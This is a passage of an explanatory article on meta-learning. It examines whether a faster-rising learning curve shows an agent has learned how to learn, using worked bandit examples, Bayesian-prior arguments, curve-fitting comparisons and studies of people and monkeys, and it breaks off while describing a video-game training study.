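# Does a faster-rising learning curve show that an agent has learned how to learn?

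## Learning curves and the two claims they are used to support

A learning curve plots a learner's score against its experience, measured in attempts, examples or hours of practice. Psychologists plot them for animals and people, and engineers plot them for computer programs. When one learner's curve rises sooner than another's, observers usually call the first learner faster, and sometimes they also conclude that it has learned how to learn. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) traces the phrase "learning to learn" to the psychologist Harry Harlow's 1949 work on monkeys. Machine-learning researchers later adopted the phrase, along with the newer word "meta-learning".

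In *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) use the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's definition of ordinary learning, under which an algorithm learns if its performance at a task improves with experience. A single rising curve can be enough to meet that definition. To say that an agent has learned how to learn is to claim that the way it learns has changed, and Binz and colleagues admit that distinguishing this from ordinary learning is often not trivial.

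### A racing agent and its two curves

Reinforcement learning is machine learning by trial and error. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, explain it with a racing game. The program that drives, called the *agent*, receives the state of the game at each moment, such as the picture of the track and its own speed, and picks an action, which sets the direction, the speed and whether to brake. The game then returns a number, the *reward*, which in this example is one for reaching the finish and zero otherwise. Later rewards count for less. If each step reduces the value of the finish by one per cent, finishing after 100 steps is worth about 0.37 and finishing after 200 steps about 0.13, so the agent does better by driving fast. The rule that turns states into actions is the *policy*, and one race is an *episode*. In deep reinforcement learning the policy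 is a neural network, and the network's adjustable numbers, its *weights*, determine which action follows from each state. Training consists of running many episodes and adjusting the weights so that the agent collects more reward.

Driving one track in one condition is a *task*. Rain makes it a different task because the car has to brake earlier than on dry asphalt, though the controls and the goal stay the same. The tasks at all levels of slipperiness form a *task family*, a set of tasks with a shared structure but different answers.

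"Learning curve" refers to two different graphs here. The *training curve* plots performance against the amount of training that changes the weights. The *within-task curve* plots performance against experience of one task, from the first attempt on. The two curves coincide for an agent that starts from nothing and practises on a single track, because every race is both training and experience with that track, but they differ once the agent trains on a family of tasks.

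*Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference. Its simplest task is a "two-armed bandit", a gambling machine with two levers, each of which pays out with its own fixed probability. Both probabilities were drawn at random for every new machine. The network played 20,000 machines for 100 pulls each while training adjusted its weights, and then 300 new machines with the weights held fixed. The training curve therefore covers 20,000 episodes, or two million pulls, while the within-task curve covers 100 pulls. On a new machine, the first pull pays out half the time on average, whatever the network has learned before, because it has no information yet about which lever is better. A player who knew the better lever from the start would win two pulls in three on average. The average within-task curve therefore starts at 0.5 and can climb towards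 0.67, and the question is how many pulls the climb takes.

On the training curve, "learns faster" means that the agent needs fewer episodes of weight changes to reach a given score, while on the within-task curve it means that the agent needs fewer attempts at a problem it has just met. An agent can be slow by the first measure and quick by the second. Wang and colleagues' network, for example, needed an enormous amount of training before it could do well on a new machine within a hundred pulls. Conversely, a racing agent might quickly settle on a cautious style that gets it round every surface and never adjust to the surface it is on, so its training curve would rise steeply while its within-task curves stayed flat.

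How fast a learning curve appears to rise depends on the unit on its horizontal axis. Hoppmann and Scholz distinguish adaptation speed (improvement per training step on a test task) from sample efficiency (improvement per unit of data). An agent that updates its weights fifty times after every race may look quick on a graph that counts races but slow on one that counts updates.

### Two claims about one curve

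Someone who cites a steep learning curve may be making either of two claims. The *speed claim* is that the agent improves quickly on this task. The *learning-to-learn claim* is that experience of other tasks has improved how the agent learns.

P(T, E, H) is an agent's average performance, where T is the task, E is the agent's experience of that task so far (what it did and what reward it received), and H is its history, everything that shaped it before it met T. The *first-attempt score* is P(T, 0, H), the agent's average performance before it has any experience of the task.

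The speed claim is that, with T and H fixed, performance rises steeply as the agent's experience of the task, E, increases. A single within-task curve can support this claim whatever the agent's history, even if the agent has no history and only a well-chosen training method.

The learning-to-learn claim concerns the effect of H on the effect of E. To examine it one needs a comparison history, H₀, that lacks the earlier tasks and is otherwise the same. Let G be the gain from feedback after n attempts:

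G(n, H) = P(T, Eₙ, H) − P(T, 0, H)

The lead that the experienced agent holds over the inexperienced one after n attempts then splits exactly into two parts:

lead = [P(T, 0, H) − P(T, 0, H₀)] + [G(n, H) − G(n, H₀)]

The first bracket is the head start the agent had before it received any feedback from the task. Only the second bracket reflects how the agent's history changes what it gains from feedback. Suppose an agent that has raced on many surfaces finishes 40% of its first races on a new surface and 70% after ten practice races, while a novice goes from 10% to 40%. Both gain 30 points, so the experienced agent's lead stays at 30 points, all of it head start. If the experienced agent had reached 90%, its lead would be 50 points, with 20 of them due to a larger gain.

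The subtraction is only a rough measure of how well an agent uses feedback, because an agent that starts at 90% can gain at most ten points. In reinforcement learning, the agent's actions also determine what it observes, so two agents that each drive ten races will see different things. An agent that brakes hard on the first straight to find out how slippery the road is collects better evidence than one that doesn't, and seeking out such evidence is part of using feedback well.

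An example from Binz and colleagues, without that complication, isolates a change in the use of feedback. A biologist has to predict the length of insects from a newly discovered species. Average lengths differ from species to species, with a mean of 10 cm and a standard deviation (the typical spread) of 3 cm, and individuals vary around their own species' average with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The biologist's best first guess is therefore 10 cm. If the first specimen measures 16 cm, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, moves her guess by 3²/(3² + 2²), or 69%, of the distance, to about 14.2 cm. A novice who also expects 10 cm, but believes that species differ by only 1 cm or so, would move by 1²/(1² + 2²), or 20%, to 11.2 cm. The biologist makes better use of the same specimen, and over many species her predictions will be closer. If she got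 her sense of the spread from measuring earlier species, she has learned to learn about insects. Learning only that the average is 10 cm would have improved her first guess without changing how she used the specimen.

For people, and for many machines, H is never empty. Thrun's *Is Learning the n-th Thing Any Easier Than Learning the First?* gives the example of a learner driver, who brings years of motor skill, familiarity with traffic, reasoning and language to the first lesson. Such a learner will improve quickly, but most of the contribution from history could still be knowledge about roads rather than a better ability to learn.

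### Broad and narrow definitions

Researchers disagree about how much of this the phrase "learning to learn" should cover. The broad definition goes back to Thrun and Pratt's *Learning to Learn* (1998). As Wang and colleagues paraphrase it, an agent has learned to learn if, on average, it improves faster at each new task than it did at earlier ones. Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks*, instead paraphrase Thrun as saying that performance at tasks from a given family improves with the number of tasks seen. The racing agent that went from 40% to 70% meets only the second definition, because it did better than a novice on the new surface but improved no faster. Vanschoren's survey *Meta-Learning* (2018) uses the term more broadly still, for any learning based on prior experience with other tasks.

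The narrow definition, which Binz and colleagues quote from Schaul and Schmidhuber, requires that experience modify the learning algorithm itself so that the modified learner is "better than the original learner at learning from additional experience". Hospedales and colleagues also prefer a narrow sense, objecting that the broad one includes several techniques that few researchers now call meta-learning, such as transfer learning and multi-task learning. For present-day neural networks, they also require that the training explicitly optimise an objective for how well the inner learner performs. A learning curve cannot show whether an agent meets this requirement, because the requirement concerns how people built the agent.

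Wang and colleagues word the broad definition of learning to learn in terms of performance, so performance data can show whether an agent meets it. An agent meets it if, over a series of new tasks of equal difficulty, its within-task learning curves tend to rise faster than the ones before. Two curves from different agents can't show even this, because neither curve shows how the agent learned before its earlier tasks.

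Under the narrow definition, the same series of curves only suggests that the agent has learned how to learn. *Towards learning-to-learn* (2018) describes a network trained to recognise one animal species, which engineers can quickly retrain to recognise another because it already has detectors for eyes and noses. The trained network improves more from a handful of photographs than an untrained one does, but the rule that turns a labelled photograph into a change of weights may be the same one it began with. The larger improvement therefore supports the broad claim without establishing the narrow one.

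The narrow definition leaves some cases unclear. Binz and colleagues list what a system can meta-learn: settings such as the step size (how far each update moves the weights), the weights from which training on a new task starts, prior beliefs, and whole learning algorithms. Starting weights are hard to classify. They can let an agent improve a lot in a few updates, which looks like a better way of learning, but they also contain the eye and nose detectors, which look like knowledge. Anyone making the narrow claim has to say beforehand what counts as the procedure and what counts as knowledge, because the two can't be told apart from the curve.

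### Inner and outer learning, and the neighbouring terms

Most accounts of meta-learning describe two nested processes. *Inner learning* adapts to a single task, as when the racing agent works out over a few laps how slippery today's track is. *Outer learning* runs across many tasks and changes whatever governs the inner process. In the notation of Hospedales and colleagues, the outer process searches for the ω that minimises the average of L(D; ω) over the task family, where ω stands for "how to learn", D for the data of one task, and L for the error that remains after learning from D with ω. Because L is measured after adaptation, the outer process selects for low error at that point, even if the first attempt is poor. Both processes change weights in some systems, but in others, such as Wang and colleagues' recurrent network, inner learning can continue with the weights fixed, through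 the network's running memory of recent actions and rewards. Outer learning has to create this kind of inner learner before it can refine it. Binz and colleagues point out that such a network with random weights is, strictly speaking, not a learning algorithm, because more data from a task do not improve its answers.

Transfer learning and multi-task learning also use several tasks, but without an outer process of this kind. In *transfer learning*, an engineer trains a model on a source task in the ordinary way and then applies what it learned to a target task. Hoppmann and Scholz compare this to inline skating all summer to prepare for a few days' skiing. In *multi-task learning*, an engineer trains a model on a fixed set of tasks together and tests it on those same tasks. *Meta-learning* trains a model over many tasks so that it learns new ones better, so the engineer should test it on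 tasks it has not seen. In *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning*, Huisman, van Rijn and Plaat (2020) find that the distinction between meta-learning and transfer learning has become less clear over time. Foundation models, the large networks that developers pre-train on vast amounts of data and then adapt to many uses, fit partly into both categories. On Hoppmann and Scholz's analysis, their training is transfer learning, while their later adaptation follows the pattern of a meta-learning test.

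All three names describe how someone trained an agent, but whether it has learned to learn depends on the result. Plain transfer may produce a model that makes much better use of feedback than before, and meta-learning may fail to produce one. Hospedales and colleagues use the term meta-overfitting for a common failure in which what the outer process learned on the training tasks does not carry over to new ones, especially when there were few training tasks. For example, a racing agent that had practised on only three surfaces might adapt to each of them within a lap but do no better than a novice on a fourth.

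## How different kinds of learning produce the same faster curve

The learning curves in a game with ten levers are simple enough to work out by hand. One lever pays on every pull and the other nine never pay. The winning lever stays the same throughout a task and is chosen at random for each new one. After the first pull, a light comes on in one of ten colours. In the training tasks, each colour corresponds to one lever, so red might always mean that lever 4 pays. Three agents each get ten attempts at every task, and an agent's score on each attempt is its chance of winning.

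Agent A ignores the light. It pulls levers at random until it wins, then stays with the winning lever. Each random pull misses with probability 0.9, so the probability that it has not won after t attempts is 0.9^t. Its score at attempt t is therefore 1 − 0.9^t, which is 0.10 at the first attempt, 0.41 at the fifth and 0.65 at the tenth.

Agent B also ignores the light and stays after a win, but it never goes back to an empty lever. Unless it has already won, it has tried t different levers by attempt t. The payout is equally likely to be on any of the ten levers, so its score at attempt t is t/10, and it is certain to win by the tenth attempt.

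Agent C has memorised which colour goes with which lever. Its first pull is a guess, because the light is still off. If the guess wins, C keeps pulling that lever. Otherwise it switches to the lever the colour indicates and stays there. It therefore scores 0.10 on the first pull and 1.00 after that.

If the colours are random, the curves for A and B stay the same because neither agent used the light. C still looks up its lever, but the lookup is now no better than a guess among the nine levers it has not tried. C wins on the first pull with probability 0.10. In the other 90% of tasks, it has a one in nine chance of winning on the second pull, so its overall probability of winning on that pull is 0.10 + 0.90 × 1/9 = 0.20. C then keeps pulling the same lever whether or not it wins, so its score stays at 0.20.

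| Agent | Colours | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 5 | Attempt 10 | Average wins in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | either | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 4.1 |
| B | either | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 5.5 |
| C | as in training | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 9.1 |
| C | random | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.9 |

The figure of 0.20 holds if C picks another lever when the colour points to the one it has just found empty. If it pulled the empty lever again, it would score 0.19, and if it followed the colour even after a winning first pull, it would score 0.10. C's training record can't show which of these it would do, because the colour never conflicted with the result of the first pull in training.

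The agent that had learned only the training tasks had the fastest curve. With random colours, C was level with B at the second attempt and behind both other agents from the third, so a test that stopped after two attempts would not show C falling behind both.

Splitting C's lead into a head start and a gain from feedback doesn't reveal its use of a stored answer either. All three agents start at 0.10, so none has a head start. By the second attempt, C has gained 90 points and B has gained 10. The whole difference is then counted as better use of experience, because the colour that triggers the stored answer arrives during the task, as part of the agent's experience.

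Wang and colleagues trained a network on a game much like C's, with eleven levers and five pulls. One lever paid 5 and nine paid 1. The eleventh paid between 0.1 and 1, and ten times its payout gave the number of the lever that paid 5. The network learned to pull the eleventh lever once, giving up some immediate payout, and then go straight to the best one. On average, this brings 20.55 (0.55 from the eleventh lever, then four payouts of 5), while searching the other ten in B's manner brings 11. The code between payout and lever held in every game, so the network was right to rely on it. Whether C's habit is a defect likewise depends on the tasks it will meet.

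### Rival explanations and their predictions

C's stored answers are one of several things that can make a curve rise faster, and most of the others would also look like quick learning on a familiar task. The explanations predict different results on a first attempt, on a held-out task from the same family, and on a task with a changed rule, where something true of every training task no longer holds.

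| Explanation of the faster curve | First attempt on a new task | Held-out task | Changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried-over knowledge | Above chance if the knowledge bears on the answer | Faster, as far as the task shares the known facts or features | Lead shrinks, or becomes a deficit where the old facts are false |
| Retrieval | Near perfect if the agent recognises the task beforehand; at chance if the cue comes later | No lead, because no stored answer fits | The old answer persists, possibly leaving the agent below a novice |
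| Head start | Above the rival | Higher start, no larger gain | The start may drop; gains stay like the rival's |
| Better exploration | At chance, or below it if looking around costs reward | Lead remains, but shrinks if both agents get the same observations | Lead remains if the same search still finds the reward |
| Step size or network size | Little or no difference | Lead remains, and agents without earlier tasks show it too | Lead may remain or reverse, since the best settings vary from task to task |
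| Luck | Could differ either way | Lead disappears over repeated runs | Lead disappears over repeated runs |
| Better learning procedure | At chance, unless the agent also has useful knowledge | Faster from the second attempt on | Lead remains only if the procedure does not depend on the broken rule |

The explanations overlap. Carried-over knowledge is a common cause of a head start, and good exploration is part of a good learning procedure. Giving A and B the same evidence helps separate the effect of exploration from that of the rest of the learning procedure. Suppose both agents receive a record showing that four different levers were empty. B now wins on its next pull with probability 1/6, because it chooses among the six levers left, while A still chooses among all ten and wins with probability 1/10. So B would keep some of its lead even if someone else had collected the evidence for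 both.

Agents can start new tasks well and still learn poorly afterwards. In *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied agents that combine objects in a grid world to make a goal object. The agents kept updating their weights as one set of tasks replaced another. Those with more varied earlier tasks began the next set close to the level they had reached on the last one. Over a sequence of ten sets, a little variety helped the agents learn new tasks, but a great deal hindered them, and their success on new tasks levelled off. Anyone who looked only at the start of each curve would have picked the agents with the most varied training as the best learners.

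Good settings or luck can make a learning curve rise faster without any earlier tasks. For their lever games, Wang and colleagues tried 100 randomly chosen settings and plotted the average of the best five. They picked those five on one half of the test games and plotted results from the other half, which guards against lucky games, but a rival with less tuning would still be at a disadvantage.

Even the last row of the table does not show that B learned how to learn, because a programmer could write B's rule in a few lines without any earlier tasks.

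### What agent B takes for granted

B does equally well whatever the light does, which makes it look like the agent with a genuine method, but its method also relies on the payout staying on the same lever, as it does in the training tasks. Suppose that after every win the payout moves to one of the other nine levers, chosen at random. B goes back to the lever that has just paid, finds it empty and crosses it off. The payout may by then be on a lever that B crossed off earlier and will never try again.

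If B's first win comes at pull k, it has 10 − k levers left to try, and the payout is on one of them with probability (10 − k)/9. Averaged over the ten equally likely values of k, B's chance of ever winning a second time is one half. A wins only once, because it never leaves the lever that paid. An agent that expected the payout to move would start a new list after every win and find the payout again within nine pulls, or five on average.

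So B fails for much the same reason as C. Both rely on knowledge of a regularity that held throughout training. C relies on the colour code, and B relies on the payout not moving.

An agent can learn from its training tasks how much to rely on such a regularity. Wang and colleagues also trained a network on two-lever games in which the payout probabilities drifted, quickly in some games and slowly in others. The network could tell which kind it was playing only from the rewards. When they fitted a simple learning model to the network's choices, the fitted step size was larger in the fast-changing games, meaning that the network gave recent rewards more weight there. Where B assumes that nothing moves, this network estimates in each game how fast the payouts are drifting. It still relies on payouts drifting in the ways it met during training.

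### Meta-learning as the acquisition of a prior

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain why knowledge and skill at learning are so hard to separate. They consider an agent with a memory that trains on many tasks. Each task θ comes up with some probability P(θ). The agent never sees θ itself, only the sequence of observations τ that the task produces, and training pushes down its average loss:

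average loss = Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_τ P(τ | θ) ℓ(π; τ)

Here π is the agent's strategy and ℓ(π; τ) is its loss on the sequence τ. For an agent that makes forecasts, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what happened.

The lever game with random colours shows what minimising this average does. Among the training tasks in which levers 3 and 7 have already turned out empty, the payout is equally often on each of the eight remaining levers. Apart from the meaningless light, these tasks look alike to the agent so far, so it has to make one forecast for all of them. The forecast with the lowest average loss gives each of the eight levers a probability of 1/8. Bayes' rule gives the same answer if all ten levers were equally likely at the start. The rule doesn't have to be programmed into the network, because tasks that share a given history already occur in the proportions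 that Bayes' rule would calculate, and training fits the network to those proportions.

On this view, the frequencies of the tasks in training become the agent's *prior*, the beliefs it brings to a new task, and learning within the task means updating those beliefs. B behaves exactly as it should if its prior is that the payout stays put and the colours mean nothing, and C behaves as it should if its prior is that the colours are a reliable code.

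The prior also limits how much experience the agent needs. The agent's forecast is an average over all the tasks it considers possible, weighted by their prior probabilities, so it gives any sequence of observations at least P(θ\*) times the probability that sequence has under the true task θ\*. Taking logarithms shows that the agent's total extra loss, compared with an agent that knew θ\* from the start, is at most log 1/P(θ\*). This limit is 3.3 bits for a task with a prior probability of one in ten and about 20 bits for one in a million. There is no limit for a task with a prior probability of zero, and an agent with B's beliefs gives probability zero to a payout that moves.

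P(θ\*) therefore measures how much the agent knew about the task before meeting it, and also limits how much the agent can lose while learning the rest. Knowing the family and knowing how to learn it are not sharply distinct here. Likewise, the average and the spread that guided the biologist measuring insects are both parts of one prior.

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested the theory on ten forecasting tasks and four two-lever games for which they could calculate the best possible strategy. They trained recurrent networks on each and compared them with that strategy. The networks' forecasts and rewards were almost indistinguishable from the ideal, and networks that started from different random weights converged on the same behaviour. This is good evidence for the theory, but only where its assumptions hold. The tasks were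 small and lasted 20 steps, and the test tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks. Mikulik and colleagues note that in harder cases the network may be unable to represent the best strategy, or training may fail to find it.

People seem to acquire priors of this kind too. In *Identifying Transfer Learning in the Reshaping of Inductive Biases* (Székely, Török and colleagues, 2024), 25 volunteers pressed keys in response to a stream of four stimuli. Every second stimulus followed a fixed repeating order, and those in between were random. After eight weekly sessions the order changed, but ordered and random stimuli still alternated. The researchers used reaction times to estimate how much of each person's behaviour reflected knowledge beyond simple links between one stimulus and the next. This measure was 0.003, no different from zero, in the first session with the old order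 and 0.053 in the first session with the new one. Volunteers who had learned the old order better also tended to learn the new one better (correlation 0.56). General practice at the task may account for part of the rise, since the same people were tested in both sessions, but the correlation is what one would expect if they had learned the alternation as well as the order.

*Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses networks that develop a learning procedure during training. In the comments, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argues that this result should not surprise anyone, because a family of lever games amounts to a single task with one hidden fact, and any good policy for such a task has to depend on what the agent has observed so far. He accepts calling the result either "conditioning on observations" or a separate learning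 algorithm. His point also applies to B and C. Each is a fixed policy that has mastered a single task if the whole family counts as one task, but that same policy is a way of learning if each placement of the payout counts as a separate task.

### What remains of the distinction

B and C still differ under the Bayesian view. Consider an agent D, which is C with a little doubt about the light. On its second pull, D goes to the indicated lever, like C, but if that lever is empty it tries the remaining untried levers, as B would. In the training tasks D scores 0.10 and then 1.00, the same as C. With random colours it scores t/10, the same as B, because the lever that the colour indicates is as good an untried lever as any other. Having memorised the code does not lower D's score, because D can still abandon the stored answer when its own results contradict it.

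Some agents can be corrected by their results and others can't, and training may not determine which kind it produces. If the code never fails in training, neither C nor D ever finds the lever empty on its second pull, so training does not favour D over C. Ortega and colleagues note more generally that how a network responds to a situation it never encountered in training depends on how well it generalises. Their theory guarantees good behaviour only for tasks in the training family.

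Agents also differ in how many tasks they can handle. Ten colours and ten levers make 100 pairings, and the code is correct in ten of them. In those ten, C always wins from its second pull onwards, but in the other 90 its score levels off at 0.11. B is slower than C in the ten but finds the payout by the tenth pull in all 100. It is reasonable to say that C has learned the training tasks and B has learned to search, as long as this means that B's beliefs fit a much larger set of tasks than C's.

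The distinction between a head start and a gain from feedback also still holds, because two priors can lead to the same first attempt but different later ones, as those of B and C do.

A claim that an agent has learned how to learn is incomplete unless it specifies a family of tasks. As Binz and colleagues note, no learning algorithm beats any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems. In the lever game, this averaging is equivalent to choosing the paying lever at random before every pull. Past pulls then carry no information, so A, B, C and D all score 0.10 at every attempt. Yet if the payout moved to a random lever after every empty pull but stayed put once found, no strategy could do better than A's wasteful search.

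Training on one family of tasks can also make an agent worse at another. Wang and colleagues trained networks on two-lever games whose payout probabilities always added up to one, so each pull of one lever also gave evidence about the other. These networks did better than a network trained on unrelated levers on new games of the same kind, but worse than it on games with unrelated levers. Some training did carry over, however. Networks trained on games with one clearly better lever did well on games where the two levers were nearly equal, though training only on nearly equal levers carried over relatively poorly.

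The number of training tasks only roughly indicates which family of tasks an agent has learned. Ortega and colleagues say that an agent trained in one maze will learn the way through that maze, while one trained on a broad class of mazes will learn how to explore. They also show that a single long stream of observations may be enough for an agent with limited memory to learn how to learn, because the agent must repeatedly return to some memory state, and each return works like the start of a new task.

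It is still hard to predict how far beyond its training an agent will be able to learn. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that agents trained in the standard way act in new situations as if they knew the uncertainties, and proposes changes to training that make them behave differently when they recognise that they lack knowledge. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) found that small models trained on a varied enough range of tasks could also learn tasks outside that range, while those trained on less varied tasks could not.

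Larger agents have given mixed results. *Vintix* (2025) describes an agent trained on 87 control tasks. It improved by trial and error on some new tasks, but performed at chance on a bin-picking task and below chance on one with a kettle. *METTA* (2026) reports more success on a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. On kinds of task absent from training, the agent's success rate was up to about 40 points higher than that of the comparison methods. But the network's internal summaries of the new tasks lay close to those of related training tasks, so the new kinds may have been more similar to the training tasks than their names suggest.

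## Measuring whether one agent learns faster

All these explanations assume that one agent learns faster than the other, which may not be true. One agent's score can stay above another's throughout training because it started higher or is rising towards a higher final score, even if both agents take equally long to get from their starting score to their final score.

### Starting level, rate and final level

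A curve that rises and then levels off takes at least three numbers to describe: a starting level S, a final level F, and a rate at which performance moves from one to the other. The two most common formulas treat the rate differently. The exponential form is

score after t trials = F − (F − S) × e^(−t/τ)

Here each trial closes the same fraction of the distance that remains. The time constant τ is the number of trials in which that distance shrinks to 37% of what it was, and the rate is 1/τ. The power form is

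score on trial n = F − (F − S) × n^(−r)

Under this formula, progress keeps slowing down. With r = 0.5, the agent halves the distance by the fourth trial, again by the 16th and again by the 64th. An exponential with τ = 100 halves it every 69 trials.

A fitted learning rate is meaningful only within the formula used to fit it, and the choice of formula can decide the result. In *Assessing the functions underlying learning using by-trial and by-participant models*, Cochrane and Green (2021) had 132 students practise one of two visual tasks, either spotting an odd patch in a texture or judging the direction of moving dots. They excluded 50 students who showed no learning and fitted five formulas to each remaining student's trial-by-trial answers. Exponential formulas fit better than power formulas for nearly all of these students. With the moving dots, most students' curves also needed an extra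 parameter that lets learning start slowly and then speed up, which gives the curve an S shape.

For the last quarter of the trials, Cochrane and Green changed the reference direction of the dots and tested whether the students learned the new direction faster than they had learned the first. Among students who had trained on the easier version, the S-shaped formula gave a reliably shorter learning time for the second direction. The plain exponential, fitted to the same answers, gave an average difference of zero. In simulations, a single student's answers were often not enough to tell whether an exponential or a power formula had produced them. Anyone who claims a difference in rate should therefore check that it still appears when they fit a different formula.

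Stopping too early makes the rate uncertain even when the formula is right. The curves 1 − e^(−t/100) and 2 × (1 − e^(−t/200)) differ by less than 0.02 over the first 30 trials, yet the second has half the rate and twice the final level. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) suggests running an agent long enough to see whether its curve levels off, then reporting a shorter stretch if early learning is what matters.

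### What the usual measures mix together

Many comparisons use a single number instead of a fitted curve. The *initial advantage* is the difference between two agents' first scores. The *time to threshold* is the number of trials an agent needs to reach a chosen score. The *area under the curve* is the sum or average of an agent's scores over some period; both rank agents the same way.

Suppose a novice's performance after t trials is 1 − e^(−t/100), on a scale where 1 is the novice's final level. Three other agents each differ from the novice in one respect. The first has already had 100 trials of equivalent practice, the second has a final level of 1.2, and the third learns at twice the rate (a time constant τ of 50 trials instead of 100).

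| Agent | First score | Gain in first 50 trials | Trials to reach 0.9 | Average over first 200 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0 | 0.39 | 230 | 0.57 |
| 100 earlier trials | 0.63 | 0.14 | 130 | 0.84 |
| Higher final level | 0 | 0.47 | 139 | 0.68 |
| Higher rate | 0 | 0.63 | 115 | 0.75 |

The agent with earlier practice reaches 0.9 at trial 130 instead of 230 because it had already practiced for 100 trials. Its performance is 1 − e^(−(t+100)/100), or 1 − 0.37 × e^(−t/100), so it starts higher than the novice but learns at the same rate, with a time constant of 100.

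Time to threshold makes all three agents look faster than the novice, though only one of them has a higher rate. The order can also change with the threshold. The agent with the higher rate reaches 0.9 before the one with the higher final level, but it reaches 0.99 later, after 230 trials rather than 174. The area under the curve ranks the agent with earlier practice first, ahead of the one with the higher rate. The gain over the first 50 trials makes the practised agent look slower than the novice, because the practised agent has less left to gain. The initial advantage isolates the starting level in this example, but it gives no information about the rate.

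These measures are still useful for other questions. If a robot earns money while it learns, its owner cares about the area under the curve, and Patterson and colleagues recommend the average over the curve for that purpose. But it cannot support a claim about how fast an agent learns. Psychologists have the same problem with short tests. In *Learning and Transfer*, Bavelier and Green (2024) warn that a single average over a brief test can make faster learning look like an advantage that was present from the first trial, or miss it altogether.

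### Head starts that the first score does not reveal

Splitting an agent's lead into a head start and a gain from feedback relies on the first-attempt score, as does the initial advantage. This works for the exponential curve, where any earlier practice immediately raises the first score, but it can fail badly for an S-shaped curve.

Consider a racing agent that receives a reward only for finishing. It may learn to steer and then to brake, and still score almost nothing until it can put a whole lap together. Let its chance of finishing after t practice races be

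1 / (1 + e^(−(t − 500)/50))

Two agents can have equal starting scores even if one has a head start. A novice starts with a 0.00005 chance of success and reaches one half after 500 races. An agent that already has the equivalent of 300 races of experience starts at 0.018 and reaches one half after 200. If the experienced agent makes one first attempt at each of twenty such tasks, about 70% of the time it will fail them all and look just like a novice. If we then subtracted the starting scores, we would attribute almost all of its later lead to better use of feedback, when it had only done part of the same learning beforehand. It would take about 165 first attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

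Comparing the whole curves gives better evidence. The experienced agent's curve matches the novice's exactly when shifted 300 races to the right, so a head start is enough to explain the difference. If no sideways shift makes the curves match, the agents differ by more than a head start.

In *Specificity of perceptual learning increases with increased training*, Jeter, Dosher and colleagues (2010) included such a shift in their formula. Groups of seven volunteers judged the tilt of striped patches for 2, 4, 8 or 12 blocks of trials, then switched to a new angle and a new position on the screen. The researchers fitted one power curve to both phases and added a parameter for the number of blocks that earlier practice was worth after the switch. Two blocks of practice gave a head start of about 1.8 blocks, so nearly all of it carried over. Twelve blocks gave a head start of 0.8 blocks with clear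 patches and almost none when visual noise masked them. The people who had practised for twelve blocks also improved more slowly after the switch than before it. A head start can slow later improvement, but the one measured in noise was too small to explain the difference there.

Jeter and colleagues point out that an agent with a head start on a power curve has a slower momentary rate. If the distance left on trial n is 1/n, a novice halves it by the second trial. An agent with three earlier trials starts at 1/4 and doesn't reach 1/8 until its fifth new trial. Someone fitting a separate power curve to each agent would conclude that the experienced one learns more slowly. The same kind of head start leaves the fitted rate unchanged on an exponential curve. On an S-shaped curve, it shortens the flat stretch at the beginning, so a plain exponential fitted to the results would tend to show a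 higher rate.

Knowledge of the answers can raise the fitted rate too, even when the fit separates that rate from the starting level. Jensen, Altschul and colleagues (2013), in *Transfer of a Serial Representation between Two Distinct Tasks by Rhesus Macaques*, taught three monkeys the order of lists of five photographs by showing them two photographs at a time and rewarding the choice of the earlier one. The next day the monkeys had to touch all five in order. They started better on these lists than on unfamiliar ones, and their fitted rate was about twice as high, but they already knew the order of those particular photographs.

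### Smooth averages of sudden learners

The curves discussed so far each describe one agent, but published curves are usually averages over many agents. An average can have a shape that none of the individual curves has.

The average score of a large group of agents can rise smoothly even if each agent jumps from a score of 0 to 1 in a single trial and stays there. If each agent that has not yet jumped has a 1% chance of jumping on every trial, the average after t trials is the share that has jumped, 1 − 0.99^t, which is almost exactly the curve 1 − e^(−t/100) in the table. The same is true of Agent A in the lever game. In any single game it goes from losing to winning in one step, and the smooth curve 1 − 0.9^t appears only in the average over games.

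The steepness of an average also depends on how alike the agents are. If one group's jumps fall evenly between trials 90 and 110, its average reaches 0.9 at trial 108. If another group's jumps fall evenly between trials 0 and 200, its average reaches 0.9 at trial 180, even though the typical agent jumps at trial 100 in both groups. An experimenter comparing the averages could report that the first group learns more steeply, when its agents only jump at more similar times.

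When Cochrane and Green averaged the data from the students who judged moving dots, a power formula fitted best, though exponential and S-shaped formulas had fitted almost all of those students individually. The remedy is to fit each agent separately, compare the fitted rates, and plot some individual curves beside the average. If the individual curves are steps, the trial on which the jump occurs is a more sensible measure than a rate.

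### Forty-five hours of video games

*Action video game play facilitates “learning to learn”* (Zhang, Chopin and colleagues, 2021) reports the human experiments that follow this advice most closely. The experiments tested whether playing shooting games makes people faster at learning unrelated tasks. Volunteers who seldom played such games spent 45 hours at home on three games, 15 hours on each. One group played *Call of Duty: Black Ops*, its sequel and *Half-Life 2*. A control group played slower games such as *The Sims 3* and *Zoo Tycoon*.

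Everyone then learned two new tasks over several days. In the orientation task, a striped patch flashed amid visual noise and people judged which way it leaned. Their score was the contrast they needed to be right 75% of the time. In the working-memory task, people heard letters while watching a square move, and said whether each letter and each position matched the one N steps earlier. Their score was the N they could manage.

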